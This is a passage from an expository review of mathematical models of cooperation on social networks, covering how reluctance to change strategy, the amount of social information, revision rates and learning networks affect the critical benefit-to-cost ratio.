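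The copying formula suggests why only the mean of θ matters, although Wang gives no derivation and calls the analysis of unequal θ "extremely challenging". When person i revises, first-order competition has a weight proportional to θ_i(1 − θ_i) and second-order competition a weight proportional to (1 − θ_i)². Someone with a high θ also keeps a newly adopted strategy for longer, in proportion to 1/(1 − θ_i). Neighbours can copy the strategy throughout that time, so each conversion of such a person counts for more. Multiplying by this factor turns the two weights into θ_i and 1 − θ_i. Both are linear in θ_i, so their averages depend only on the mean of θ. The corresponding function of s is curved, which is why spread in s, unlike spread in θ, is a disadvantage.

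One possible complication is that people with a high θ change strategy slowly, so the chains of copying that determine who shares a strategy with whom run at uneven speeds. On a lattice, the distance between two chains changes by the same kind of random step whichever chain moves next. Uneven speeds therefore affect how long the chains take, but not how likely two nearby chains are to meet before they drift far apart. In a large population where high and low values of θ are well scattered, the critical ratio should then be close to that of a homogeneous population with the same mean θ. This argument applies to lattices and is not a theorem about all regular networks, but it agrees with Wang's simulations.

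A person's θ can still greatly affect whether a particular strategy takes over. Under neutral drift on a regular network, a strategy that starts with someone whose θ is 0.8 is five times as likely to take over as one that starts with someone whose θ is 0. This advantage applies to whichever strategy that person has, so it helps cooperation and defection equally unless θ depends on the strategy.

### When cooperators and defectors have different θ

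Wang also considers the case in which everyone has the weight θ_C while cooperating and θ_D while defecting, so a person who changes strategy also changes weight. Wang suggests that cooperators might follow their conscience and resist change, which would make θ_C larger. Defectors might equally believe that their strategy is shrewder and keep it, which would make θ_D larger.

Under weak selection, if the two weights θ_C and θ_D differ, selection favours cooperation if and only if θ_C > θ_D. The payoffs have almost no influence. In simulations with 100 people and five neighbours each, cooperators' advantage grew with the gap between the weights.

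The mechanism is easiest to see if payoffs have no effect at all (δ = 0). The number of cooperators rises when a defector copies a cooperator and falls when a cooperator copies a defector. Every link between a cooperator and a defector offers one opportunity for each change. On a regular network the two opportunities are equally likely to come up, because each person is equally likely to revise and has the same number of neighbours to choose from. The only difference is the chance of actually copying, which is 1 − θ_D for the defector and 1 − θ_C for the cooperator. For each step up there are therefore on average

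q = (1 − θ_C)/(1 − θ_D)

steps down, however the cooperators are arranged. Their number follows a biased random walk between 0 and N, and a lone cooperator takes over with probability

(1 − q)/(1 − q^N)

This result is known from the voter model, in which people copy a random neighbour's opinion and play no game. In *On a Voter Model with Context-Dependent Opinion Adoption*, Becchetti, Bonifaci and colleagues (2023) let the chance of accepting a neighbour's opinion depend on both opinions. They proved the formula for every regular network, and remarked that the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities behaves like "a fitness of sorts" although their model contains no selection. They also showed that if both opinions are equally hard to give up, the fixation probabilities are the same as in the ordinary voter model, but agreement takes longer.

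*Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) had earlier built the same idea into its definition of fitness. In its biased voter model, people revise with a probability inversely proportional to their fitness and then copy a random neighbour, so fitter people reconsider less often.

The table shows the effect for 100 people with no influence from payoffs.

| θ_C | θ_D | A lone cooperator takes over | A lone defector takes over |
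|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 0.0003% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% | practically never |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0003% | 10% |

With θ_C = 0.1 and θ_D = 0, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is ten times its value under neutral drift. The same difference of 0.1 has a much larger effect in the fourth row because it makes defectors there twice as likely as cooperators to give up their strategy. The effect of a difference also grows with population size. According to *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007), which describes the same random walk on regular networks, a fitness advantage outweighs chance once the population is larger than roughly one divided by the advantage. A difference of 0.01 has little effect among 20 people but is decisive among 10,000.

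Payoffs have a weak effect by comparison. For death-birth updating with 100 people, five neighbours each, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula of Wang and colleagues implies that payoffs lower a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. Raising θ_C from 0 to 0.005 cancels this reduction. At b = 10, well above the critical ratio of 5.4, payoffs raise the chance to about 1.4 per cent, and a θ_D of 0.01 cancels the gain.

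The imbalance is partly a product of the weak-selection limit. As δ goes to zero, so does the effect of payoffs, while the gap between θ_C and θ_D stays fixed and must eventually outweigh them. Wang writes that this advantage surpasses the mechanisms for cooperation that earlier work had identified under weak selection, but those mechanisms act through payoffs, so the limit shrinks their effect without shrinking the gap. If people respond strongly to payoffs, a small gap in θ need not decide the outcome.

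### Does this explain cooperation or assume it?

Wang reads the result as evidence for the importance of moral mechanisms and suggests that differences of this kind may be a fundamental driver of cooperation, but the mathematics does not support so strong a conclusion. The last row of the table is the third with the labels exchanged, so if defectors are the ones who hold on to their strategy, defection spreads by the same arithmetic. The condition θ_C > θ_D also does not include the benefit b, so cooperation would spread even if b were zero and cooperators bore the cost for nothing. So would any other habit that people are slow to give up, such as wearing a particular colour.

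The model also assumes that conscience depends on a person's current strategy. A defector who copies a cooperator immediately acquires the cooperator's reluctance to change, and loses it when they return to defection. This is possible if cooperating changes how people see themselves. It is less plausible if reluctance is a lasting trait, in which case θ belongs to the person and helps both strategies equally.

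Even if θ comes with the strategy, cooperators may not keep their advantage. Cooperators might have a weight of 0.1 and most defectors a weight of 0, until a new kind of defector appears with a weight of 0.2. When payoffs have little effect, the new defectors have the same advantage over cooperators that cooperators had over the old defectors. To explain cooperation, a theory would have to show why defectors cannot become just as stubborn.

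The result shows that if cooperators are slower to change than defectors, for whatever reason, a small difference can sustain cooperation in a game whose payoffs work against it. Whether people differ in this way is an empirical question. A study that measures only the average θ of a population cannot answer it, because the same average is compatible with a gap in either direction.

### When cooperators and defectors consult different numbers of neighbours

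The amount of social information behaves quite differently when it depends on strategy. Wang let people consult s_C neighbours while cooperating and s_D while defecting, with the same θ for both. On a regular network the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = [ 4θ(N − 1) + (1 − θ)(A_C + A_D)(N − 2) ] / [ (1 − θ)(A_C + A_D)(N/d − 2) − 4θ ]

where A_C = (1 − 1/s_C) × d/(d − 1), and A_D is the same expression with s_D. The two quantities appear only as a sum, so exchanging s_C and s_D leaves the threshold unchanged. Wang confirmed this in simulations with 100 people and five neighbours each.

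There is no built-in bias here because s, unlike θ, affects how often a person changes strategy only when payoffs differ. The symmetry arises because the criterion compares a lone cooperator among defectors with a lone defector among cooperators, so each strategy is the common one in one half of the comparison. In the donation game, swapping all cooperators and defectors also leaves the strength of second-order competition the same, so the two values of s carry equal weight.

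The formula is the earlier average of 1 − 1/s with half the weight on each strategy, and the same concavity applies. For θ = 0.25, the critical ratio is 10.3 if cooperators and defectors each consult three neighbours, 10.6 if one group consults four and the other two, and 13.8 if one consults five and the other one. Wang suggests that cooperators may be more popular with their neighbours and so get information more easily. This would help cooperation exactly as much as giving defectors the same extra information. If defectors instead lost as much information as cooperators gained, keeping s_C + s_D fixed, the unequal split would make cooperation harder.

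## Mathematical results when individuals revise at different speeds or can observe different neighbours

Hubs make cooperation slightly harder even when everyone follows the same rule. For 100 people who ignore their own payoffs and have six neighbours on average, the critical ratio is 6.68 on a regular network and about 7.2 on the scale-free networks that Wang and colleagues simulated. The critical ratio can fall again if people differ in how often they revise or in which neighbours they can observe over a long period.

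### Why hubs raise the threshold

Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the published version of the preprint on revision rates, give an approximation that shows where the penalty comes from. When everyone revises equally often, it reduces to the death-birth formula for regular networks, (N − 2)/(N/d − 2), with two changes: d is the mean degree, and an effective population size replaces N:

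N_e = N × (mean degree)² / (mean squared degree)

On a regular network, N_e equals N. Hubs raise the mean squared degree, which makes N_e smaller. If the mean squared degree is 58 instead of 36, a network of 100 people has an N_e of 62, and the threshold is 7.2. Most people's strategies on such a network trace back to the same few hubs, so two people who are far apart are more likely to share a strategy, and a cooperator's rivals are more likely to have cooperators around them too.

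In the extreme case of a star, the effective size is so small that the denominator is zero, which makes the critical ratio infinite, as mentioned earlier. If hubs keep the same number of neighbours while the population grows, the penalty shrinks and the critical ratio approaches the mean degree.

### Why older simulations found that hubs help

By contrast, in the best-known result about hubs, scale-free networks sustained more cooperation than regular ones. Santos and Pacheco (2005), in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*, started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and measured how much cooperation survived. Their players added up their payoffs instead of averaging them, and responded to payoff differences much more strongly than they would under weak selection.

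Adding up payoffs instead of averaging them changes who looks successful. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that a cooperating hub has fifty neighbours, half of them cooperators. Its payoffs add up to 25 × 3 − 50 = 25. One of its neighbours is a defector whose only other neighbour also defects. This defector earns a total of 3, so it has good reason to copy the hub. With averaged payoffs, the hub earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5, so the comparison favours defection.

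A defecting hub in the same position would earn even more, 75 in total, but its payoff falls towards zero as its neighbours copy it and stop cooperating. The payoff of a cooperating hub rises as its neighbours copy it. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, describe this as positive feedback for cooperators and negative feedback for defectors. They also found that averaging payoffs can eliminate the advantage of networks with hubs.

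Other work also finds that the way payoffs are counted matters. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) cites four earlier studies in which the advantage of scale-free networks disappeared with averaged payoffs. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) compares accumulated and averaged payoffs and reports far more cooperation with accumulated payoffs over a substantial range of prisoner's dilemmas. With accumulated payoffs, cooperation can succeed even under pairwise comparison, a rule that never favours it on regular networks when selection is weak. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, 1,000 players with four neighbours on average used this combination, and cooperators came to dominate on scale-free networks but not on regular ones. *Scale-free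 networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) also uses accumulated payoffs, but some of its scale-free networks failed to maintain cooperation, so the distribution of degrees cannot be the whole explanation.

Meng and colleagues offer another explanation for the conflict. They argue that the older copying rules make people switch strategy infrequently, which gives clusters of cooperators time to form around hubs. When they kept the older measure of success, the average share of cooperators, but used death-birth updating with equal revision rates, networks with hubs did worse than regular ones, so the measure cannot account for the conflict. The two explanations are compatible, since a hub with a large accumulated payoff rarely meets a neighbour worth copying and so rarely changes. If hubs help because they change slowly, slowing them down directly should give the same benefit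 with averaged payoffs.

### Slowing the hubs down

Meng and colleagues gave each person i a revision rate λ_i. Person i is the next to revise with probability λ_i divided by the sum of all the rates, and everyone uses the death-birth rule. They compared a lattice, a small-world network, a random network and a scale-free network, each with about 100 people and a mean degree of 6. They ran ten million simulations for each estimate, with δ = 0.01.

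With equal rates, the lattice had the lowest threshold for cooperation of the four networks and the scale-free network had the highest. When each person's rate was 1 divided by their degree, the order reversed, and the scale-free network's threshold fell below 6, the value given by the simple rule b/c > d. The effect was stronger when rates fell faster with degree, up to 1 divided by the fourth power of degree. When rates rose in proportion to degree, the original order returned and the scale-free network's disadvantage grew.

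A double star shows how this works. It has two hubs, each surrounded by its own set of leaves, which are people with only one neighbour. According to Meng and colleagues, when a lone cooperator takes over such a network it usually does so in four stages:

1. Cooperation reaches one of the hubs.
2. The hub's neighbours copy it and form a stable cluster of cooperators.
3. Cooperation spreads to the other hub.
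4. The remaining people follow.

Cooperation is most at risk in the second stage, when the hub has just started to cooperate but nearly all its neighbours still defect. If the hub revises again soon, it will probably go back to defection. When the hub and leaves revise at equal rates, the hub may well switch back before many leaves have copied it. If a hub with ten neighbours has a rate of 1/10, each leaf gets ten chances to revise, on average, for every one the hub gets. By the time the hub revises again, most of its neighbours are likely to cooperate, and it will probably copy a cooperator.

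### How much influence a slow hub has

Slowing a hub down also makes it more influential. A person's influence, π_i, is the probability that their current strategy eventually takes over the whole population under neutral drift. Person i's strategy loses its place at i when i revises, at rate λ_i. It gains a place when a neighbour j revises, at rate λ_j, and happens to choose i from among j's d_j neighbours. The gains and losses, weighted by the influence of the place concerned, must balance:

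λ_i π_i = the sum of λ_j π_j / d_j over all neighbours j of i

In the solution, π_i is proportional to d_i/λ_i. Substituting d_i/λ_i for π_i makes the left side d_i. On the right, each of the d_i neighbours contributes d_j/d_j = 1, so the sum is also d_i.

Maciejewski and colleagues use the smallest example, a line of three people, to show that death-birth updating favours well-connected positions. If all three revise at the same rate, the person in the middle has an influence of 1/2 and the two at the ends have 1/4 each. If the person in the middle revises half as often, their share rises to 2/3 and the others fall to 1/6 each. On a larger network, a hub with fifty neighbours has 25 times the influence of someone with two if both revise equally often, and 625 times if each person's revision rate is one divided by their number of neighbours.

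The next table applies this to a double star of 20 people, with two linked hubs and nine leaves attached to each. The leaves always revise at a rate of 1. The thresholds follow from Meng and colleagues' exact formula, but their article does not report this example.

| Hubs' revision rate | Influence of each hub | Influence of each leaf | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (equal to degree) | 5% | 5% | 7.7 |
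| 1 (same as leaves) | 26% | 2.6% | 2.7 |
| 1/10 (1/degree) | 46% | 0.5% | 1.3 |

The critical ratio for a ring of 20 people, with two neighbours each, is 2.25. So the double star is worse than the ring when everyone revises equally often, but much better when its hubs revise slowly.

Hubs that update slowly promote cooperation, once the benefit is large enough, because they keep a strategy long enough for its effect on their neighbours to change their own payoff. A hub that cooperates ends up among cooperators, who exchange benefits with it, and the whole cluster becomes attractive to copy, whereas a hub that defects ends up among defectors and earns nothing. Slow updating strengthens both feedbacks. Influence alone does not explain the result, because it depends on a hub's position and is the same whether the hub cooperates or defects.

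Meng and colleagues compared how many cooperating neighbours a cooperator has with how many a rival two steps away has. When all individuals update at the same rate, the cooperator has on average one more, as in the older theory. When each individual's update rate is 1/degree, the difference is more than one, so a smaller benefit is enough to cover the cost of cooperating. The difference is less than one when the rate equals the degree.

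### The exact condition and the best rates

The exact critical ratio has a compact form. It uses the same meeting times T(m) of the chains of copying as on regular networks, except that the average now gives each starting person a weight proportional to their degree:

(b/c)* = T(2) / [ T(3) − T(1) ]

The relevant rival is two steps away. The longer the two chains take to meet, the more likely the rival is to defect and avoid the cost. The benefit depends on the difference between the cooperator's neighbours, one step away, and the rival's neighbours, up to three steps away. Cooperation needs the closer group to resemble the cooperator more than the farther group does. On a regular network, T(2) is proportional to N − 2 and the denominator to N/d − 2, which gives the earlier formula.

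The revision rates matter only through their effect on the meeting times. When two chains are at i and j, the one at i moves next with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), so chains tend to stay longer at people who revise slowly. In the double star, one time unit is the average interval between a leaf's revisions. With equal rates, a hub's chain takes on average 2.1 units to meet the chain of one of its own leaves and 10.8 to meet that of a leaf on the other side. With slow hubs, these averages are 1.6 and 55. Slowing the hubs therefore makes people around the same hub more alike and the two sides much less alike.

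The formula also shows that slow hubs cannot help cooperation on a single star. Any walk of one or three steps on a star has the hub at one end and a leaf at the other, so T(3) equals T(1) and the critical ratio is infinite whatever the rates are. A cooperating cluster needs another part of the network to compete with.

For large networks, Meng and colleagues derive a rule of thumb. The threshold falls below the mean degree if, on every link, the person with more neighbours revises more slowly, and it rises above the mean degree if that person revises faster. Their correction to the mean degree has the sign of the sum, over all links, of

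(d_i − d_j)(λ_i − λ_j)/(λ_i + λ_j)

If rates are unrelated to degree, the positive and negative terms tend to cancel. Variation in speed is therefore not enough, because the effect depends on which people are slow. On regular networks every term is zero, and the thresholds that Meng and colleagues calculated barely changed when they drew the rates from four very different distributions. A more detailed version of the approximation also agreed closely with their simulations on two networks of face-to-face contacts, recorded in an office building and a high school.

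The exact calculation requires a meeting time for every pair of people, which means 4,950 simultaneous equations for a population of 100. Meng and colleagues used this calculation to build an optimisation method, OptUpRat. It starts with equal rates, calculates how the threshold responds to a small change in each person's rate, adjusts all the rates accordingly and repeats. On scale-free networks it slowed the hubs, generally sped up people with few neighbours and reached a much lower threshold than on a lattice. Even on the lattice, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the best rates it found were unequal and lowered the threshold slightly, although random variation in rates has almost no effect there.

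The benefit is not confined to the donation game. In a general two-player game, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, and T and S the payoffs of a defector and a cooperator who meet. Selection favours cooperation when

R > P + (T − S) × (C* − 1)/(C* + 1)

where C* is the critical ratio of the donation game on the same network with the same rates. A lower C* therefore makes cooperation easier in any game where T exceeds S, including the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Meng and colleagues also let new cooperators or defectors appear whenever the population had become uniform, and followed it over a million rounds. Average payoffs were higher with slow hubs than with equal rates, and lowest with fast hubs.

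All these thresholds assume that a new cooperator is equally likely to appear anywhere. Maciejewski and colleagues warn that this assumption matters on networks with hubs, because a new cooperator's prospects depend on its position. If new behaviour arises from mistakes in copying, it will appear mostly among people who revise often. When hubs revise slowly, those people are at the leaves, where a new cooperator's prospects are worst.

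The more important assumption is that well-connected people revise more slowly. Meng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people differ in how quickly they process information and make decisions. This supports unequal rates, but does not show that rates fall with the number of neighbours. People with many contacts might just as well revise more often because they receive more news, and the same theory would then predict less cooperation than at equal rates.

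### When people play on one network and learn from another

In the models so far, people could copy anyone they played with. In *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026) have everyone play the donation game with all their neighbours on a fixed network, but a person who revises can observe and copy only their current neighbours on a second network, the learning network. The learning network contains some of the fixed network's links and changes after every g rounds. One person revises in each round. People ignore their own payoffs when they revise, as in death-birth updating, and selection is weak.

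Zhao and colleagues built realistic learning networks from logs of social contacts in an office, a high school and a village. Two people could learn from each other in any period when the log recorded a contact between them. On all three networks, the critical ratio was lower than when people could always learn from everyone they played with. Shorter periods, which contain fewer contacts, lowered it further. The pattern held when they shuffled the times of the contacts or activated links at random, so it does not depend on the particular daily routines of an office or school.

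People in sparse learning networks have fewer sources on average than people in dense ones, and the number of sources varies more from person to person relative to that average. Zhao and colleagues tested these differences separately on a lattice where everyone plays with eight neighbours. The critical ratio is 20.44, the value that the regular-network formula gives for 25 people, whether everyone can learn from all eight neighbours, only six or only four. With the average held at six or four, making access unequal lowers the critical ratio, and greater inequality lowers it further.

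The explanation of Zhao and colleagues centres on a quantity they call reciprocity intensity, R, which measures how closely learning follows the flow of benefits. It is high when people who receive benefits from a cooperator are likely to copy that cooperator and so return the benefits. In a mean-field approximation, which replaces individual meeting times by their average η̂ over all pairs, the critical ratio is

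(b/c)* ≈ (η̂ − 1) / [ (η̂ + 1)R − 2 ]

When everyone plays with d neighbours, the formula of Zhao and colleagues for R simplifies to

R = (1 + ρ)/(2d)

Here ρ is the number of learning links one person has divided by the number their learning partner has, averaged over all learning links in both directions. If access is equal, every ratio is 1 and R = 1/d, however many sources each person has, which is why the threshold on the lattice did not change. If every learning link instead joins someone with six sources to someone with two, the ratios are 3 and 1/3, their average is 5/3, and R is a third higher than with equal access. In a very large population, the approximate threshold for people who play with eight neighbours would then fall from 8 to 6. The average of a ratio and its inverse is never below 1, so unequal access can raise R on a regular game network but cannot lower it.

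On such a link, the person with six sources is also visible to six people, because learning links run both ways, and so has three times the influence of the person with two. This is the d_i/λ_i result with equal rates and with learning links in place of neighbours. The person with two sources copies each of them half the time, so a cooperator who benefits this person has a good chance of being copied and receiving a benefit in return.

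In the ordinary model, where people learn from everyone they play with, the same inequality raises the threshold. R is then always 1 divided by the mean degree, so hubs don't increase reciprocity but still reduce the effective population size. In populations of 100 with a mean degree of 6, Zhao and colleagues found that the threshold rose with inequality from 6.68 when the two networks coincided, but fell from the same value when only the learning network was uneven.

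### Why unequal access can be harmless, harmful or helpful

This seems to contradict the finding that, on regular networks, unequal amounts of social information, s, make no difference when people ignore their own payoffs and do harm when people consider them. The results differ because the models differ in how long a person sees the same set of neighbours. In the model of Wang and colleagues, people draw a new sample at every revision, which leaves neutral drift unchanged. Unequal s can then affect only how strongly payoffs act, and no one gains influence from it.

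If people can see only the same few neighbours for a long time, drift follows the learning network instead, and those who are visible to many others gain influence at the expense of those who are not. The threshold moves only when the restriction is both lasting and unequal. On the lattice with equal access, a lasting restriction does not move it.

The speed at which the learning network changes connects the two cases. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit grew with g, the number of rounds between changes. At g = 10, the threshold was sometimes no lower than with full access. At most ten people in a population of 50 can then revise before the links change, so most people never use the same set of sources twice, and the process is close to drawing new sources at each revision.

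Very slow change also has a drawback. An unequal learning network with few links often falls into separate pieces, and cooperation cannot spread between them. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, cooperators on a single fixed version of such a network took over one piece and then stopped spreading. When the links changed, the number of cooperators jumped each time new connections opened up, until they had taken over the whole population. Presenting the versions with the highest R first worked best, and when the versions were sparse and very unequal, this order cut the critical ratio by nearly half.

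Zhao and colleagues also asked who should have the most learning links when the game network has hubs. Their algorithm, GenUINe, distributes a fixed number of links unequally according to a chosen ranking of the people. They tested it on two artificial networks and two from the contact data. Cooperation did best when people with many game partners had few learning links, and worst when the same people were hubs on both networks. This seems to conflict with any general advice to give hubs more influence. In the model of Meng and colleagues, a hub that revises slowly helps cooperation by gaining influence, but in the model of Zhao and colleagues, taking learning links away from a hub helps cooperation even though the hub loses influence. The slow hub keeps all its links to the people who benefit from its cooperation, while removing a hub's learning links shifts learning towards people with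 few game partners, each of whom returns a larger share of what they receive.

In the model, learning links run both ways, so a person who can observe many others can also be copied by many others. In many real settings observation is not mutual, as when thousands of people watch a well-known figure who pays attention to only a few. Influence under neutral drift depends on who watches a person and on how many others those watchers also watch. Measuring how much information people have is therefore not enough to tell whether a real population meets the conditions of this result.

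## Mathematical results when hubs use information differently

Hubs that revise slowly can make cooperation easier, and a high θ makes a person slow to change. But people with a high θ also compare their own payoff with their neighbours', which usually hurts cooperators. So it is unclear whether cooperation does better when well-connected people trust their own experience or ignore it. Wang uses heterogeneous imitation to study this question and how many neighbours a hub should consult.

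### The model and the condition for cooperation

In heterogeneous imitation, the copying formula is the same as for a uniform population, except that each person i has their own θ_i and s_i instead of a common θ and s.

If payoffs have no effect, i copies a random neighbour with probability 1 − θ_i, whatever s_i is. Under neutral drift, θ_i therefore works exactly like a revision rate of 1 − θ_i. The influence of a slow hub, d_i/λ_i, becomes

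π_i proportional to d_i/(1 − θ_i)

In *Voter Model with Time dependent Flip-rates*, Baxter (2011) derived the same weight, degree divided by revision rate, for people on a network who copy the opinions of random neighbours.

Selection favours cooperation if the following sum is positive on average over the arrangements that neutral drift produces:

sum over all cooperators i of π_i × the average over i's neighbours j of [ ξ₁ × (u_i − u_j) + ξ₂ × (u_i − ū_j) ]

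Here u_i and u_j are payoffs, and ū_j is the mean payoff of j's neighbours. The two competition rates are

ξ₁ = (1 − θ_i)(θ_i + θ_j)

ξ₂ = (1 − θ_i)(1 − θ_j) × d_j(s_j − 1) / [ s_j(d_j − 1) ]

The rate ξ₁ applies to first-order competition, and it contains both θ_i and θ_j because either person may revise. The rate ξ₂ applies to second-order competition to be copied by j, and its last factor runs from 0 when j consults one neighbour to 1 when j consults all of them. If j has no other neighbours, i has no rival there and the term drops out.

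The factor 1 − θ_i appears in both rates and in the denominator of π_i, so it cancels. Every link then counts equally, with a first-order weight of θ_i + θ_j and a second-order weight of 1 − θ_j times the last factor. Raising θ therefore adds first-order competition on fifty links for a hub with fifty neighbours, but on only two for someone with two neighbours. θ still affects the rest of the condition because it changes who tends to share a strategy with whom under neutral drift, and therefore the payoffs being compared. The amount of social information changes neither of these.

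### Who should consult the most neighbours

Wang first gives everyone the same θ and shares out a fixed total of social information. The optimisation chooses a whole number s_i between 1 and d_i for each person, keeping the sum fixed, so as to maximise

the sum over all links, in both directions, of ξ₂/(ξ₁ + ξ₂)

This is the second-order share of competition, summed over the network. Solving a matching problem gives the worst allocation. On a scale-free network, the best allocation lowered the critical ratio, while the worst made cooperation harder and could even lead selection to favour spite.

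In the best allocations, s rose with degree but varied relatively little. Both features follow from the objective. When θ is the same for everyone, the share on a link depends only on the person who is revising, and it counts once for each of that person's neighbours. Information given to a hub therefore improves more links, but each further neighbour consulted improves them by less. At θ = 0.5, letting someone with three neighbours consult a second one adds 0.82 to the objective, and letting them consult the third adds 0.18. Letting a hub with thirty neighbours consult a sixth adds 0.26. The hub should therefore get a sixth source after the person with three neighbours gets a second, but before that person gets a third. When θ is high, the best s grows roughly with the square root of degree, so someone with sixteen times as many neighbours should consult about four times as many.

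However, the objective is a proxy that contains no payoffs, so an allocation that maximises it need not have the lowest critical ratio. Meng and colleagues minimised the critical ratio itself when they searched for the best revision rates. The same would be possible here with little extra computation. Because s does not affect neutral drift, the meeting times would have to be calculated only once, and simple sums would then give the critical ratio of any allocation.

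The proxy fails completely at θ = 0, where there is no first-order competition. The second-order share is then 100 per cent on every link where the person revising consults at least two neighbours. All such allocations score equally well on the objective, although their critical ratios can differ.

Wang's direct comparisons are more informative. They cover many allocations on a scale-free network, which differ in their variance and in their rank correlation with degree, a measure that runs from −1 to 1. The critical ratios follow different patterns at high and low θ:

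| | Best allocation of s | What makes cooperation harder |
|---|---|---|
| **High θ** | Rises with degree, low variance | More variance, or a weaker or negative correlation with degree |
| **θ = 0** | Rises with degree, high variance | Less variance |

A network of six people shows the same pattern. Cooperation did best when s rose with degree, gently at θ = 0.5 and steeply at θ = 0. In both cases, it did worst when the people with the fewest neighbours had the most information.

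The advantage of high variance at θ = 0 is surprising, since unequal s has no effect at θ = 0 on a regular network. But on an uneven network, cooperators compete more successfully in some neighbourhoods than in others, so it matters where payoffs most influence copying. A steep allocation leaves many peripheral people with only one source, so they copy at random, and it concentrates payoff comparisons around the hubs. Wang's results imply that cooperators do relatively well there on the scale-free networks tested.

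This is not true of every network with hubs. Another of Wang's examples has ten people in two stars, each with a hub and four leaves, joined by a link between one leaf of each star. The condition above gives this double star a critical ratio of 2.7 when everyone consults all their neighbours and ignores their own payoff. If the hubs consult only two of their four neighbours, the ratio falls to 2.5, because cooperators here compete more successfully around the two linking leaves than around the hubs.

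Variance in s also has to be tied to degree to be useful. Wang and colleagues had already tried three distributions of s on scale-free networks without tying s to degree. The critical ratio was the same for all three at θ = 0, and unequal s made cooperation harder at higher θ, just as on regular networks.

Wang suggests that organisations and public health campaigns could promote cooperation by giving well-connected people targeted information. The model's results support giving hubs more sources than others, at least on the scale-free networks tested, but how many more they should get depends on θ. A steep allocation that works well among people who ignore their own results could do harm among people who rely on them.

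### When well-connected people trust themselves more

Wang studies personal information through simulations and numerical examples. Whether θ was rising, falling or equal made no difference on a regular network, but on a scale-free one cooperation did best when θ rose with degree and worst when it fell. Cooperation did better still when hubs had both a high θ and the share of social information that the optimisation assigned to them.

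Whether it is better to give hubs the higher or lower values of θ depends on the average θ. Wang shuffled the same values among people to vary their correlation with degree. When the average was low, giving hubs the lower values helped slightly. As the average rose, giving them the higher values became better, and the benefit kept growing.

Wang then divided people into hubs and leaves and changed only the hubs' θ. With the leaves fixed at a high θ, raising the hubs' θ first raised the critical ratio and then lowered it. Wang also looks for this pattern in data from the software site GitHub. If the leaves' θ was high enough, hubs with a very high θ did better than hubs that ignored their own payoff (θ = 0). In a uniform population playing the donation game, by contrast, θ = 0 is always best.

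The double star shows the same rise and fall when the average θ is fixed, so that the leaves' θ falls as the hubs' θ rises. In one set of examples with an average of about 0.2, cooperation did worst when everyone had the same θ. Giving the hubs a very high θ helped cooperation even when it raised the average. In a second set, with an average around 0.4, cooperation did worst when the hubs had the lowest θ, although this also lowered the average.

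### Why the threshold rises and then falls

Wang describes the pattern but does not separate its causes. The copying rule suggests that two effects may be involved. A hub with a higher θ adds first-order competition on all its links, which hurts cooperators. It also changes strategy less often, which helps cooperators in the same way as a low revision rate.

In the double star, each hub has four neighbours, the two linking leaves have two each and the other six leaves have one. If everyone has θ = 0, influence is proportional to degree. The degrees add up to 18, so each hub has 4/18, or 22 per cent, of the influence. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* gives the same result for people who copy at random. If the hubs have θ = 0.8 and the leaves stay at 0, each hub's weight rises from 4 to 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. The total rises to 50, so each hub has 40 per cent of the influence.

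The next table separates the two effects. Its thresholds do not appear in the article. They were calculated from Wang's condition, with leaves at θ = 0 and everyone consulting all their neighbours. The fourth column describes hubs that are as slow as their θ implies but ignore their own payoff. The last column describes hubs that weigh their own payoff but reconsider often enough to make up for their reluctance, which at θ = 0.8 means five times as often as a leaf.

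| Hubs' θ | Influence of each hub | (b/c)*, both effects | (b/c)*, slowness only | (b/c)*, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.9 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| 0.95 | 47% | 2.6 | 1.8 | 21.5 |

When the hubs' θ is low, the harm from raising it outweighs the benefit. An increase from 0 to 0.2 puts noticeable weight on first-order competition but slows the hubs by only a fifth. Near the top of the range, an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the first-order weight on each of a hub's links but halves how often the hub changes.

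This does not fully explain the fall in the third column, since the harm in the last column keeps growing while the gain from slowness levels off. The two effects also interact, because slow hubs make first-order competition less damaging. A larger benefit b always favours a cooperator's direct neighbours on average when everyone changes equally often, but not always when hubs are slow, although Wang treats the neighbours' advantage as universal. Most neighbours of a slow cooperating hub have copied it, so the hub receives more benefits than a linking leaf whose other contact belongs to a defecting star. Across the hubs' links in this example, a larger b hurts cooperators when the hubs' θ is 0.6 but slightly helps them when it is 0.8. Cooperators still bear the cost c, but extra weight on these comparisons does less harm than before.

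The same reasoning explains why the average θ matters. A hub at 0 changes only a quarter more often than leaves at 0.2, and its low θ removes first-order competition from all its links. But it changes five times as often as leaves at 0.8, which is the fast-hub case that Meng and colleagues found so harmful. In the double star with leaves at 0.8, selection never favours cooperation if the hubs are at 0 or 0.8. Selection favours cooperation above a ratio of about 21 if the hubs are at 0.96, and above about 9 if they are at 0.98.

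Cooperation can also do worse when everyone has the same θ than when hubs have either a higher or a lower θ than leaves. In the double star with an average θ of 0.16, the critical ratio is 5.0 if everyone has the same θ, 4.7 if the hubs have 0 and the leaves 0.2, and 3.3 if the hubs have 0.8 and the leaves 0. On a regular network, only the average θ appears to matter.

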